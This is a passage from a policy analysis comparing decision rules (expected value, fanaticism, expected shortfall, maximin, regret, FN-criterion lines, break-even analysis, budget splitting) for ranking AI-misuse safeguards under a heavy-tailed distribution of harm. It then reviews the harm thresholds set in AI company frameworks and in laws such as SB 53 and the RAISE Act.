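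Pindyck's figures also support Weitzman's main point. In the last column of the table, the expected value rises eightfold when the limit is raised from 5°C to 100°C, and no observation of the climate could show where the limit belongs. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics, and the replies weaken those ideas less than they weaken the infinite result. An office that counts only deaths among people now alive can at least use the world population as its limit, but the limit is much higher and much harder to estimate for an office that also counts the loss of future generations.

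### The chance that the risk argument is wrong

Every calculation so far assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show what happens when it might not be. Let X be a catastrophe and A the event that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A published risk estimate supplies only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose a report puts that probability at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe given such a flaw, the overall probability is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

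The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose in about 1–2% of drug administrations, even though lives depend on it. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. Even if the calculations are correct, the model may leave out something important, or the theory behind it may be wrong.

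*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an extreme case in which a physicist who assessed particle colliders spoke of a probability below 10^(−40) that the Large Hadron Collider would create a dangerous black hole. The paper argues that such a figure cannot be the probability of a disaster, because the chance that the estimate is mistaken is much larger.

The correction matters only for very low estimates. Righetti's annual chance of an epidemic without further AI help is 0.15%. If there is a 10% chance that his model is badly wrong and the true figure is then 1%, the overall chance rises to 0.24%, a change smaller than the width of his interval. But if another model puts the annual chance of an attack that kills a billion people at one in a million, it implies 1,000 expected deaths a year. If there is a 10% chance that this model is badly wrong and the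 true probability is then one in 10,000, expected deaths rise to about 10,900 a year. More than 90% of those deaths come from the case in which the model is wrong.

Ord and colleagues agree that a mistake is as likely to make an ordinary estimate too high as too low. When an estimate is close to zero, though, the true value can't be much lower. Their formula also requires the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is wrong, which nobody has a good way to estimate. An advocate of a worst-case safeguard could therefore justify almost any spending by choosing a large enough number for that probability.

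A second, independent argument makes a large error much less likely. If two models each have a 10% chance of being badly wrong and their errors are unrelated, there is a 1% chance that both are. In the example above, this lowers expected deaths from 10,900 to about 2,000 a year. But the forecasters who reviewed Righetti's model had read his reasoning before giving their own numbers, so their agreement with him isn't independent and reduces the uncertainty much less.

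### What more data would change

The error in the estimated tail index is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attacks recorded. The unseen share falls more slowly as the record grows. At α = 1.1, doubling the record from 1,000 attacks to 2,000 lowers it only from 53% to 50%. Both improvements also depend on the tail index staying the same while the office waits for more data. If AI changes who attacks and which weapons they use, 30 years of data will come from several different distributions, and the oldest attacks may be a poor guide to the next ones.

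A longer list of epidemics would hardly help estimate the ceiling on an epidemic's size, but other kinds of evidence might. Corral suggests studying how the size of an epidemic grows with the area it can spread through, which would require knowing where every death occurred. Computer simulations could partly replace those records if the simulated epidemics spread like real ones. This approach would at least base the upper end of the curve on how diseases spread rather than on a convenient formula.

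The ambiguity in an expert's interval is the easiest to reduce, because the analyst can also ask for the chance of more than 100 million deaths. An expert who answers one in 2,000 has something like the lognormal in mind, and one who answers one in 90 has something like the Pareto. It is much harder to check whether the expert is right, since even the higher figure implies only one such epidemic in 90.

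To deal with errors in the model itself, an office would do better to pay for a second model, built by people who have not seen the first, than for more precise inputs. Righetti thinks that government agencies with private information may be able to narrow the range for his least certain input, the share of capable people who would attempt an attack. For anyone who counts both people now alive and future generations, the limit depends mainly on how much worse it would be to lose all future generations than to lose everyone now alive, and no evidence about attackers or diseases can determine that.

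## Decision rules for ranking safeguards under an unknown tail

An office has to spend its budget long before anyone can know what the tail looks like. Economists, philosophers and safety engineers have proposed several rules for this situation, and they rank the two safeguards in the worked example differently. The worst-case safeguard removes 40% of the harm from attacks that kill more than 1,000 people. The frequent-harm safeguard costs the same and removes 10% of the harm from smaller attacks. Unless otherwise noted, the comparisons below use a tail index of 1.4, the central estimate from the main terrorism record. Some of the rules also depend on how a safeguard works, so the comparisons assume that each safeguard stops its share of attacks outright and leaves the others unchanged.

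### Expected value

At an index of 1.4, the frequent-harm safeguard prevents 295 expected deaths a year and the worst-case safeguard prevents 222, so an office that follows expected value buys the first. This rule is a case of expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (how to choose means to one's ends). For a public budget, the rule's main attraction is that it counts every death equally, whatever the size of the attack. Its defenders add that it saves the most lives over a long run of decisions. That argument is weaker when the tail is heavy, because even a long run may not include the one event that dominates the average.

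When the tail index is uncertain, the rule averages the deaths each safeguard would prevent over the possible values of the index. If the office considers 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 equally likely, the frequent-harm safeguard still ranks first, preventing an average of 296 deaths against 259 for the other. But a 2% chance that the index is 1.1 is enough to reverse the ranking, and an office could not determine from any record of attacks whether that chance is 2% or 0.5%.

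Economists who use expected value to set total spending can justify very large sums. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of Jones's model, spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people don't need to believe in a 90% chance of disaster to act.

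Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They warn governments against relying on the value of future generations instead, since that argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Neither work ranks safeguards, and Jones's 1% is the risk from AI in general, not just from misuse.

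### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Philosophers call it *fanaticism* to prefer a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to a certain but modest one. Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. The same problem arises with harm: a fanatical office would accept 1,000 certain deaths to remove a tiny chance of something vastly worse.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why this is hard to avoid. Almost everyone would consider a 99% chance of 10,000 deaths worse than 1,000 certain deaths. A 98% chance of 100,000 deaths seems worse again. If each further step multiplies the deaths by ten and lowers the probability by 1% of its value, the chance falls to one in a million after about 1,375 steps. If every step makes things worse, the final gamble must be worse than the 1,000 certain deaths.

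There are three ways to respond. One is to adopt a *reckless* theory and accept the conclusion. Another is to adopt a *timid* theory and reject a step, which means holding that at some point a tiny reduction in probability outweighs any increase in harm, however large. The third is to deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C. Beckstead and Thomas find all three unpalatable, and their result means that an office cannot reject a rule merely because it has an uncomfortable consequence.

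Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts recklessness because the alternatives seem worse. One problem with the alternatives is that they can be sensitive to small differences in probability. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper compares a vast payoff with a minuscule one that is very slightly more likely. Someone who rejects fanaticism, but thinks that rankings should stay the same when every payoff is multiplied by the same amount, must sometimes choose the minuscule payoff. Wilkinson also argues that the ranking of two options can depend on events that neither can affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. For example, if there is a limit to how bad history as a whole can be, an extra million deaths matters less the more people have already suffered. An office would then need to know about ancient plagues to choose between safeguards.

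Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues against always maximising expected utility, because someone who does so will accept gambles that almost certainly leave them poor and close to death, such as giving their money to a stranger who promises an astronomically large reward. Monton would treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. A budget office faces a similar problem, because an advocate can always describe a larger catastrophe, and an office that paid for protection against each one would almost certainly buy nothing useful.

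The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000. If the office ignores the worst 1 in 10,000 years, it disregards attacks that kill more than about 193,000 people. The expected number of deaths prevented by the worst-case safeguard then falls from 222 to 195 a year, and the break-even index falls from 1.35 to 1.32. Ignoring such small chances therefore makes little difference when α is well above 1. It matters far more when most of a safeguard's expected benefit comes from a single remote event. A one-in-a-million annual chance of an attack that kills a billion people counts as 1,000 deaths a year under expected value, but as zero under Buffon's cutoff.

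The cutoff is difficult to apply. An annual chance of 1 in 20,000 falls below it, but the same risk over a century is about 1 in 200. Suppose a thousand pathogens each have a 1 in 20,000 annual chance of causing an epidemic. An office that considers them one by one ignores them all, although the chance of at least one epidemic is about 5% a year. Adding up the risks first avoids this mistake, but small differences in probability near the cutoff still have large effects. A 1 in 9,999 chance of a billion deaths counts as about 100,000 expected deaths, while a 1 in 10,001 chance counts as none.

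A *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position, permissivism, on which a reasonable person may leave some options unranked and so avoid both fanaticism and its rejection. Permissivism is an honest response to the paradox, but it doesn't help the office choose.

The dispute is narrower for an office that counts only people now alive, because the chain of ever worse gambles reaches the world population after seven steps. If that office maximizes expected value, it would never let 1,000 people die to remove a chance of less than 1 in 8 million that everyone dies. If it also counts future generations and values their loss at 10^16 years of life, the figure Millett and Snyder-Beattie used, the limit falls to about 1 in 200 billion, which is too small for any model of attackers to estimate.

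### Comparing options by their differences

When α is 1 or less and harm has no ceiling, expected deaths are infinite whichever safeguard the office buys, and comparing the totals gives no answer. The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed a way round this in *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008). Take each possible state of the world, subtract the value of one option from the value of the other, and average the differences:

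relative expectation of A over B = Σ pᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the probability of state i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of options A and B in that state. A is better if the result is positive.

In the standard illustration, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are infinite, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that the player has a three in four chance of winning no more than $4. A second game that pays $1 more for every sequence of tosses is plainly better, but its expected winnings are also infinite. Under Colyvan's rule, the second game is better by exactly $1.

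Counting the deaths a safeguard prevents, rather than the deaths that remain, already applies this idea by comparing each safeguard with having none. In the earlier model, where the worst-case safeguard works less well against larger attacks, it prevents 3,270 more deaths a year than the frequent-harm safeguard at α = 0.9. If it instead removes a fixed 40% of the harm at every severity, the difference is infinite and still in its favour.

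The rule fails when the office must choose between two worst-case safeguards. Suppose one removes 40% of the harm from engineered pathogens and the other removes 40% of the harm from attacks on power grids, and both kinds of attack have an index below 1. The difference is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The rule also depends on which attacks each safeguard stops, so two safeguards that leave the same probability of every death toll may rank differently. A ceiling on harm removes both problems, but the rule then gives the same answers as expected value and depends just as much on where the ceiling is set.

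### The worst few per cent of attacks

*Expected shortfall* is the average harm in the worst stated percentage of outcomes. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the average death toll in the worst fraction p of attacks is

expected shortfall = [α / (α − 1)] × m × p^(−1/α).

The smallest attack in that group has size m × p^(−1/α), and the average attack is α/(α − 1) times as large. In the example, the worst 1% of attacks each kill at least 268 people, and 939 on average. The worst-case safeguard lowers the average to 734, and the frequent-harm safeguard lowers it only to 922. Prevented attacks still count in the total, as attacks that kill nobody. An office that uses this rule therefore buys the worst-case safeguard, and would do so at any index up to almost 2.

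International banking rules use expected shortfall to set how much capital banks must hold against trading losses, because a bank fails when it suffers a loss it cannot absorb. Similarly, hospitals and emergency services can treat the victims of many small attacks over a year, but an attack with thousands of casualties in one day may overwhelm them. Expected deaths leave out the additional harm this would cause.

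The drawback of expected shortfall is that it does not count people who die in smaller attacks. At α = 1.4, attacks outside the worst 1% cause 73% of all deaths. The choice of percentage is also arbitrary and can decide the ranking. If the office averages over the worst 100%, expected shortfall equals the mean and the frequent-harm safeguard ranks first.

The rule also does not make the unknown tail less of a problem. When α falls from 1.5 to 1.3, the mean rises from 30 deaths per attack to 43, but expected shortfall over the worst 1% of attacks rises from 646 to 1,497. At α = 1 or below, expected shortfall is infinite unless there is a ceiling on deaths per attack.

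The office can avoid that difficulty by limiting the probability that harm exceeds a stated level. Suppose it wants no more than a 10% annual chance of an attack that kills over 1,000 people. The chance is 14.7% without safeguards, 9.1% with the worst-case safeguard and 14.7% with the other, so only the worst-case safeguard meets the limit. The office doesn't need to know the mean or the ceiling to apply this rule, and it could roughly check the 14.7% against ten years of attack data.

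A probability limit still requires the office to choose a harm threshold, and that choice can affect the ranking. Attacks that kill more than 100 people happen 4.0 times a year, and the frequent-harm safeguard lowers that to 3.6, while the worst-case safeguard lowers it only to 3.9. With a threshold of 1,000 deaths, the rule also treats an attack that kills 1,001 people the same as one that kills a billion. An office could meet its limit by preventing attacks that kill a few thousand people while leaving a pandemic just as likely as before. A probability limit is therefore a poor choice for anyone whose main concern is the far tail.

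### Maximin and least regret

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely that outcome is. In the example, the two safeguards rank equally under maximin, because the worst-case safeguard, which stops 40% of large attacks, leaves the largest possible attack just as bad if it gets through. The worst-case safeguard would rank higher only if it made the largest attack less deadly, as a stockpile of vaccines might.

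The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Maximin* (2020), considers the rule a terrible guide to most regulation because it can require enormous spending on a remote danger, or the loss of a technology that would have saved many lives. He thinks it can make sense when the worst case is catastrophic, regulators cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, and eliminating the danger does not itself impose very high costs. The case for using the rule is stronger when the distribution of harm has a heavy tail.

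The worked example meets some of these conditions. By choosing the worst-case safeguard, the office gives up about 300 prevented deaths a year, a small loss beside an attack that kills millions. But the office is rarely as ignorant as the argument requires. It can tell from the news that attacks killing a thousand people do not happen every month, and most forecasters will give at least a range for the chance of an epidemic. A strict control on AI help with biology may also delay new medicines, the kind of loss that worries Sunstein.

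When probabilities are unknown, the office can also choose the option that minimises its largest possible *regret*, meaning how much worse off it would be than if it had known the truth. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies this rule in a model that divides computing power among AI research, safety work and customers when nobody knows how productive the safety work will be. Regret in that model is the excess probability of catastrophe compared with an informed choice.

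In the safeguards example, regret is the number of deaths the office failed to prevent by choosing the wrong safeguard. If α could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.0, the worst regret is 190 deaths a year for the worst-case safeguard and 2,370 for the frequent-harm safeguard, so the office should buy the worst-case safeguard. If α must lie between 1.3 and 1.5, the figures are 150 and 111, and it should buy the frequent-harm safeguard. The rule needs no probabilities, but its answer depends only on the most extreme values in the range, so someone who wants a particular answer can argue for a range that produces it.

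### Societal-risk curves

Engineers who assess chemical plants, dams and tunnels often plot an *FN-curve*, which shows how many accidents a year kill at least N people, for every value of N. They draw a straight *criterion line* on the same logarithmic chart to show the permitted frequency for each N. If the curve rises above the line anywhere, the risk is unacceptable.

A line with a slope of −1 allows accidents that kill ten times as many people to happen a tenth as often, and a line with a slope of −2 allows them only a hundredth as often. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that with a slope of −1, frequency multiplied by deaths is the same everywhere on the line. Suppose both lines permit accidents with at least ten deaths once in 100,000 years. For accidents with at least 1,000 deaths, the first line permits one in 10 million years and the second one in a billion. The steeper line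 in effect gives each death in the larger accident 100 times the weight of a death in the smaller one. Dutch guidelines for hazardous installations used a slope of −2 on the view that society finds one large disaster worse than many small accidents with the same total deaths.

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give a formula for how far a system exceeds a line with slope −a:

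v = max over N of [F(N) × N^a / L].

F(N) is the number of accidents a year with at least N deaths, and L is the permitted frequency at one death. A v of 3 means that at the worst point on the curve, accidents are three times as frequent as the line allows.

On a logarithmic chart, the FN-curve of a Pareto distribution is a straight line with slope −α. With α = 1.4, the curve is steeper than a criterion line of slope −1, so it exceeds that line most at the smallest attacks. Measured against that line, the frequent-harm safeguard lowers v by about 10% and the worst-case safeguard lowers it by less than 0.1%. The same curve is flatter than a criterion line of slope −2, so it exceeds that line most at the ceiling. With this second line, the worst-case safeguard lowers v by 40% and the frequent-harm safeguard has no effect. For any tail index between 1 and 2, the choice of criterion slope determines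 the ranking.

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that such lines lead to unreasonable and inconsistent judgements. The example shows an unreasonable one. With a slope of −1, the worst-case safeguard prevents 222 deaths a year but gets almost no credit, because the test depends on a single point of the curve.

Evans and Høj illustrate the inconsistency with two systems. On average, one has an accident that kills ten people once every ten years, and the other has an accident that kills 100 people once a century. Each exactly meets a limit of 1/N accidents a year with at least N deaths. Assessed together, they should be allowed twice as many accidents and should again exactly meet the limit. But the combined frequency of accidents with at least ten deaths is 0.11 a year, against a limit of 0.2, so v is only 0.55.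 The verdict therefore depends on how an official divides up the risks.

Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected *disutility*, an average of harm that can give extra weight to large accidents. A simple version counts an attack with N deaths as N^k. With k = 1.2, ten times as many deaths is about 16 times as bad. The break-even index in the example then rises by k − 1, from 1.35 to 1.55, so the worst-case safeguard ranks first at α = 1.4. This method uses the whole curve and gives consistent answers when the office combines risks. However, expected disutility is infinite without a ceiling whenever k is at least as large as α, so an office strongly averse to disasters depends on the ceiling even when the mean number of deaths is finite.

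### Break-even analysis

An office that cannot estimate the probability of a rare attack can instead calculate how likely the attack would have to be for a safeguard to be worth its cost. If the safeguard costs c a year and removes a fraction w of the risk of an attack that causes a loss M, the break-even annual probability is c/(wM).

John Mueller and Mark Stewart made this method well known in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They examined the increase in American homeland security spending after 2001, about $75 billion a year. They calculated that the extra measures would be justified only if they dealt each year with 1,667 otherwise successful attacks like the car bombing attempted in Times Square in 2010, or more than four a day. The result is persuasive because four such attacks a day is implausible on any reasonable forecast of terrorism. But the number required depends on the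 size of the attacks. Stopping a few attacks on the scale of 2001 could justify the same spending, and if the tail is heavy, most of the benefit may come from stopping those.

Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette (2008) used an insurance-industry model to estimate the expected annual loss from all terrorism, rather than from a single attack. They then calculated how much a proposed rule on border documents would have to reduce the risk to pay for itself. With an expected loss of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how casualties are valued, the required reduction was 7% to 13%. If the true loss was half as large, the required reduction doubled. Averaging over the whole distribution suits heavy tails better than picking one attack, but it relies on the uncertain mean that break-even analysis was supposed to avoid.

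Brian Jackson and David Frelinger applied the method to AI in an October 2025 report for RAND. According to RAND's *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks* page, it examines what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. The report used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to construct AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more, according to Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). A safeguard that costs $10 million a year and stops 40% of incidents would pay for itself if a $10 million incident would otherwise happen 2.5 times a year, or a $10 billion incident once in 400 years. Jackson argues that the total cost of frequent incidents well below the level of a national catastrophe could be very large, and could even outweigh the benefits of AI. Much of this concerns AI systems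 that fail on their own, but the arithmetic is the same for misuse.

Break-even analysis is easy to misuse when the possible harm is vast. At $14.2 million per life, a $10 million safeguard has to prevent only 0.7 deaths a year to break even. One that removes 40% of the risk of an attack that kills a million people pays for itself even if the attack would happen only once in 570,000 years. Almost any worst-case safeguard passes that test, and so does the frequent-harm safeguard, which prevents nearly 300 deaths a year. The office can fund only one, so it should compare them with each other. In the earlier example with separate rare and common attacks, the worst-case safeguard ranked higher only if the rare attack happened more often than once in 1,300 years. That threshold is much harder to meet, and well-informed people disagree about whether the rare attack meets it.

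### Splitting the budget

Offices seldom have to put all their money into one safeguard. The first million dollars spent on a safeguard usually pays for its most effective measures, and later millions pay for less effective ones. When that is true, an office should divide its budget so that the last dollar spent on each safeguard prevents the same number of deaths.

Suppose that the effect of each safeguard grows with the square root of what the office spends on it, so that half the budget achieves 71% of the full effect. Let A be the number of deaths the worst-case safeguard would prevent with the whole budget, and B the number for the frequent-harm safeguard. The best share of the budget for the worst-case safeguard is A²/(A² + B²).

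| α | Deaths prevented with all the money on the worst-case safeguard | All on the frequent-harm safeguard | Half on each | Best share for the worst-case safeguard | Deaths prevented with the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2,776 | 406 | 2,250 | 98% | 2,806 |
| 1.2 | 955 | 361 | 931 | 87% | 1,021 |
| 1.3 | 435 | 324 | 537 | 64% | 542 |
| 1.4 | 222 | 295 | 366 | 36% | 369 |
| 1.5 | 120 | 270 | 276 | 16% | 295 |
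| 2.0 | 8 | 198 | 146 | 0.2% | 198 |

The best share of the budget is very sensitive to the tail index α, falling from 64% to 16% as α rises from 1.3 to 1.5. Across that range, an even split prevents at most about 20 fewer deaths than the best split. It also prevents more deaths than spending the whole budget on either safeguard. Officials who cannot agree on α between these values lose little by dividing the money equally. If α is 1.1, however, an even split prevents about 560 fewer deaths than the best split.

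This result depends on both safeguards having steeply diminishing returns from the first dollar. Some safeguards don't work below a minimum size. If a DNA screening system and a fraud monitoring system each need $6 million before they work, an office with $10 million should choose one. Even returns that diminish from the first dollar can start too low to justify any spending. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm deciding how much to spend on defending its AI systems. The best amount is zero until the loss from a breach, multiplied by the AI's capability, passes 1 in the model's units. Above that threshold, the best spending per unit of AI is one less than the square root of the product, so it is 1 when the product is 4 and 2 when the product is 9.

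*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a limit on total spending that Gordon and Loeb proved for information security in 2002. Under broad assumptions about diminishing returns, the best investment never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. In the example, attacks that kill more than 1,000 people cause 555 expected deaths a year, worth $7.9 billion, so the limit for the worst-case safeguard would be about $2.9 billion. A budget of $10 million is far below that. When the index is 1 or less, the limit depends on the ceiling because the expected loss does.

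### Which safeguard each rule favours

The choices below are for a tail index of 1.4, except where the last column gives a different assumption.

| Rule | Safeguard it favours | Assumption that decides the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Frequent-harm | α is above 1.35 |
| Ignoring the worst 1 in 10,000 years | Frequent-harm | α is above 1.32 |
| Relative expectation | Frequent-harm | α is above 1.35; with α at 1 or below and no ceiling, a fixed 40% effect favours the worst-case safeguard |
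| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of attacks | Worst-case | α is below about 2, and only the worst 1% count |
| At most a 10% annual chance of an attack with over 1,000 deaths | Worst-case | The stated harm is 1,000 deaths; at 100 deaths, the frequent-harm safeguard does more |
| Maximin | Neither | The worst-case safeguard stops some large attacks but does not make the others less deadly |
| Least regret, α from 1.3 to 1.5 | Frequent-harm | Values outside the range are impossible |
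| Least regret, α from 1.1 to 2.0 | Worst-case | An index of 1.1 is possible |
| Criterion line with slope −1 | Frequent-harm | α is above 1 |
| Criterion line with slope −2 | Worst-case | α is below 2 |
| Expected disutility, k = 1.2 | Worst-case | Ten times as many deaths is about 16 times as bad |
| Break-even comparison, separate processes | Worst-case, if the condition holds | Attacks that kill a million people on average happen more than once in 1,300 years, and common attacks have an index of 1.5 |
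| Splitting the budget | Both, with 36% for the worst-case safeguard | Effects grow with the square root of spending |

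## Which harms companies and laws put first, and who objects

AI companies and legislatures had to choose a rule without knowing how heavy the tail of harm was, and most of them chose a threshold. The leading companies publish frameworks that describe the worst harms their models could help cause and the tests and safeguards they promise for them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, lawmakers used these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

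### Where the thresholds lie

The California and New York laws mentioned earlier set the lowest thresholds, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. California's law counts harm from a single incident, so smaller incidents over a year can't be added together to count as a catastrophe. OpenAI uses similar thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the California law and the EU's code of practice. The EU's AI Act itself defines systemic risk by a model's reach and by its effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, without a numerical threshold.

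OpenAI's own threshold is much higher. Its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must also be plausible, measurable, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the Critical level for hacking for the first time. The definition may soon change, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

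Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves legal thresholds to separate documents. The closest it comes to a number is a footnote on new chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. If that damage is measured by the roughly 15 million excess deaths of 2020 and 2021, the threshold is 300,000 times the 50 deaths in the state laws.

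*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It covers only such harms because waiting for one to happen before deciding how to prevent it would be too dangerous. By that reasoning, a harm that already happens regularly falls outside the category, however large the total harm. DeepMind leaves it to society to decide which harms are severe, so outside reviewers of one of its safety cases had to supply their own definition in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

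| Document | Threshold | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | One incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same numbers | A risk, as in California |
| OpenAI's compliance framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses | One incident |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No number | Effects that spread widely |
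| OpenAI's own framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No period or incident specified |
| Anthropic's policy | No number; COVID-19 as the comparison for new weapons | One event |
| Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind | No number; significant harm to humanity | One incident |
| Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case | More than $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | One incident |

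Both the type and the size of an attack matter. OpenAI's compliance framework covers hacking, manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A truck bomb that kills 168 people far exceeds the threshold of 50 deaths, but AI help with ordinary explosives fits none of these categories. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. Anterola and colleagues found that the company dropped the category from its policy in February 2026, after an earlier version had put off deciding where to set the threshold. They add that OpenAI defines its hacking threshold by what a model can do, while DeepMind uses the expected harm the model adds, so the same model could cross one threshold and not the other.

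### What a threshold does to a ranking

If an office counts only harm above a threshold, it ignores harm below it, however often that harm recurs. One attack a week that kills 49 people and injures nobody else causes about 2,500 deaths a year, none of which would count under a 50-death threshold. In the cybercrime model discussed earlier, a strong public AI model adds $7.2 billion a year in losses from ordinary malware, but each victim loses about $20,000, far below a $1 billion threshold.

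A threshold can also reverse the ranking of the two safeguards in the worked example. At a tail index of 1.4, the frequent-harm safeguard prevents 295 deaths a year and the worst-case safeguard prevents 222. If the office counts only attacks that kill more than 50 people, it still counts all 222 deaths prevented by the worst-case safeguard, but only 128 of those prevented by the frequent-harm safeguard. With a threshold of 1,000 deaths, it counts none of the deaths prevented by the frequent-harm safeguard.

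The next table gives the share of all expected deaths in the example that each threshold leaves out.

| Threshold | α = 1.1 | α = 1.4 | α = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | 15% | 47% | 80% |
| 1,000 deaths | 37% | 84% | 99% |
| 1 million deaths | 68% | 99% | More than 99.9% |

A low threshold is a reasonable shortcut when the tail is very heavy, because most of the harm lies above it. But at the tail index found in the main terrorism record, even the lowest threshold in use leaves out almost half of the deaths.

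### Who deals with the harm below it

A catastrophic-risk framework is only one of a company's policies. OpenAI says in its framework that its other safety measures cover many harms below the threshold, and Anthropic refers to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it moved some risks of political manipulation out of the framework and now handles them through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models.

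OpenAI has since tightened its rules on ordinary violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes changes from October 2026 under which ChatGPT gives all users less detail about past mass attacks, including how the attackers got their weapons, even if the information is available elsewhere. ChatGPT also stops giving teenagers practical information about weapons, and it can end the conversation if a user seems fixated on violence. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the police in the third quarter of 2026. In November it released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, which it describes in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Such abuse is frequent, and death tolls and dollar figures would not capture its harm.

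Fraud, extortion and murder are crimes whether or not the offender used AI. But criminal law mostly punishes the offender and doesn't make AI companies test whether their models can write scams.

The fact that a framework leaves out fraud or shootings therefore doesn't show that the company neglects them. But outsiders can check less of the work on these harms than of the work on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's policy requires public reports on catastrophic risk and provides for outside experts to review them, while OpenAI's first report on preventing violence is not due until early 2027.

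### Why companies put the worst harms first

OpenAI says it set the high bar because it wants the most severe risks to receive attention "commensurate with their magnitude". It tests for biological capabilities before chemical ones because a biological attack could do more harm. A separate framework probably also keeps more visible problems from drawing attention away from this work. Complaints from fraud victims and news reports of shootings create pressure to act, whereas a pandemic that has not happened has no victims to demand action.

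Shah and colleagues emphasise the lack of a chance to learn. Developers have to prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence that a model can do the harm, which the paper calls an *evidence dilemma*. In the earlier example with separate rare and common attacks, delaying either safeguard by a year led to the same 300 expected deaths if a rare attack happened about once in 1,300 years. If common attacks were twice as frequent as the office thought, it would find out within a year or so. It could go centuries without discovering the same mistake about rare attacks, and the attack that revealed it would kill a million people.

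This is a good reason to build worst-case safeguards early and to leave a margin for error. It is a weaker reason to give them most of the money every year, since an advocate could make the same argument about any catastrophe that has never happened. Shah and colleagues do limit which risks they address, postponing work on the most speculative ones and concentrating on those where they can foresee how AI would gain the necessary abilities.

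Irreversibility is harder to use to distinguish catastrophes from common attacks. Stolen money can sometimes be repaid, but a death in a shooting is as irreversible as a death in a pandemic. The distinction holds only for losses that a society might never recover, such as its institutions or its future generations. An office that counts only deaths among people now alive gets no reason from irreversibility to rank a catastrophe higher than its death toll already does.

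### The case for conventional attacks

In September 2026, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense, that AI companies were neglecting the more likely danger of terrorist attacks with conventional weapons. Terrorists kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and many of their attacks fail because of incompetence or poor logistics. AI could help them overcome both problems. Brobst cites groups such as ISIS, which trains supporters to use AI, and some of the attacks described earlier.

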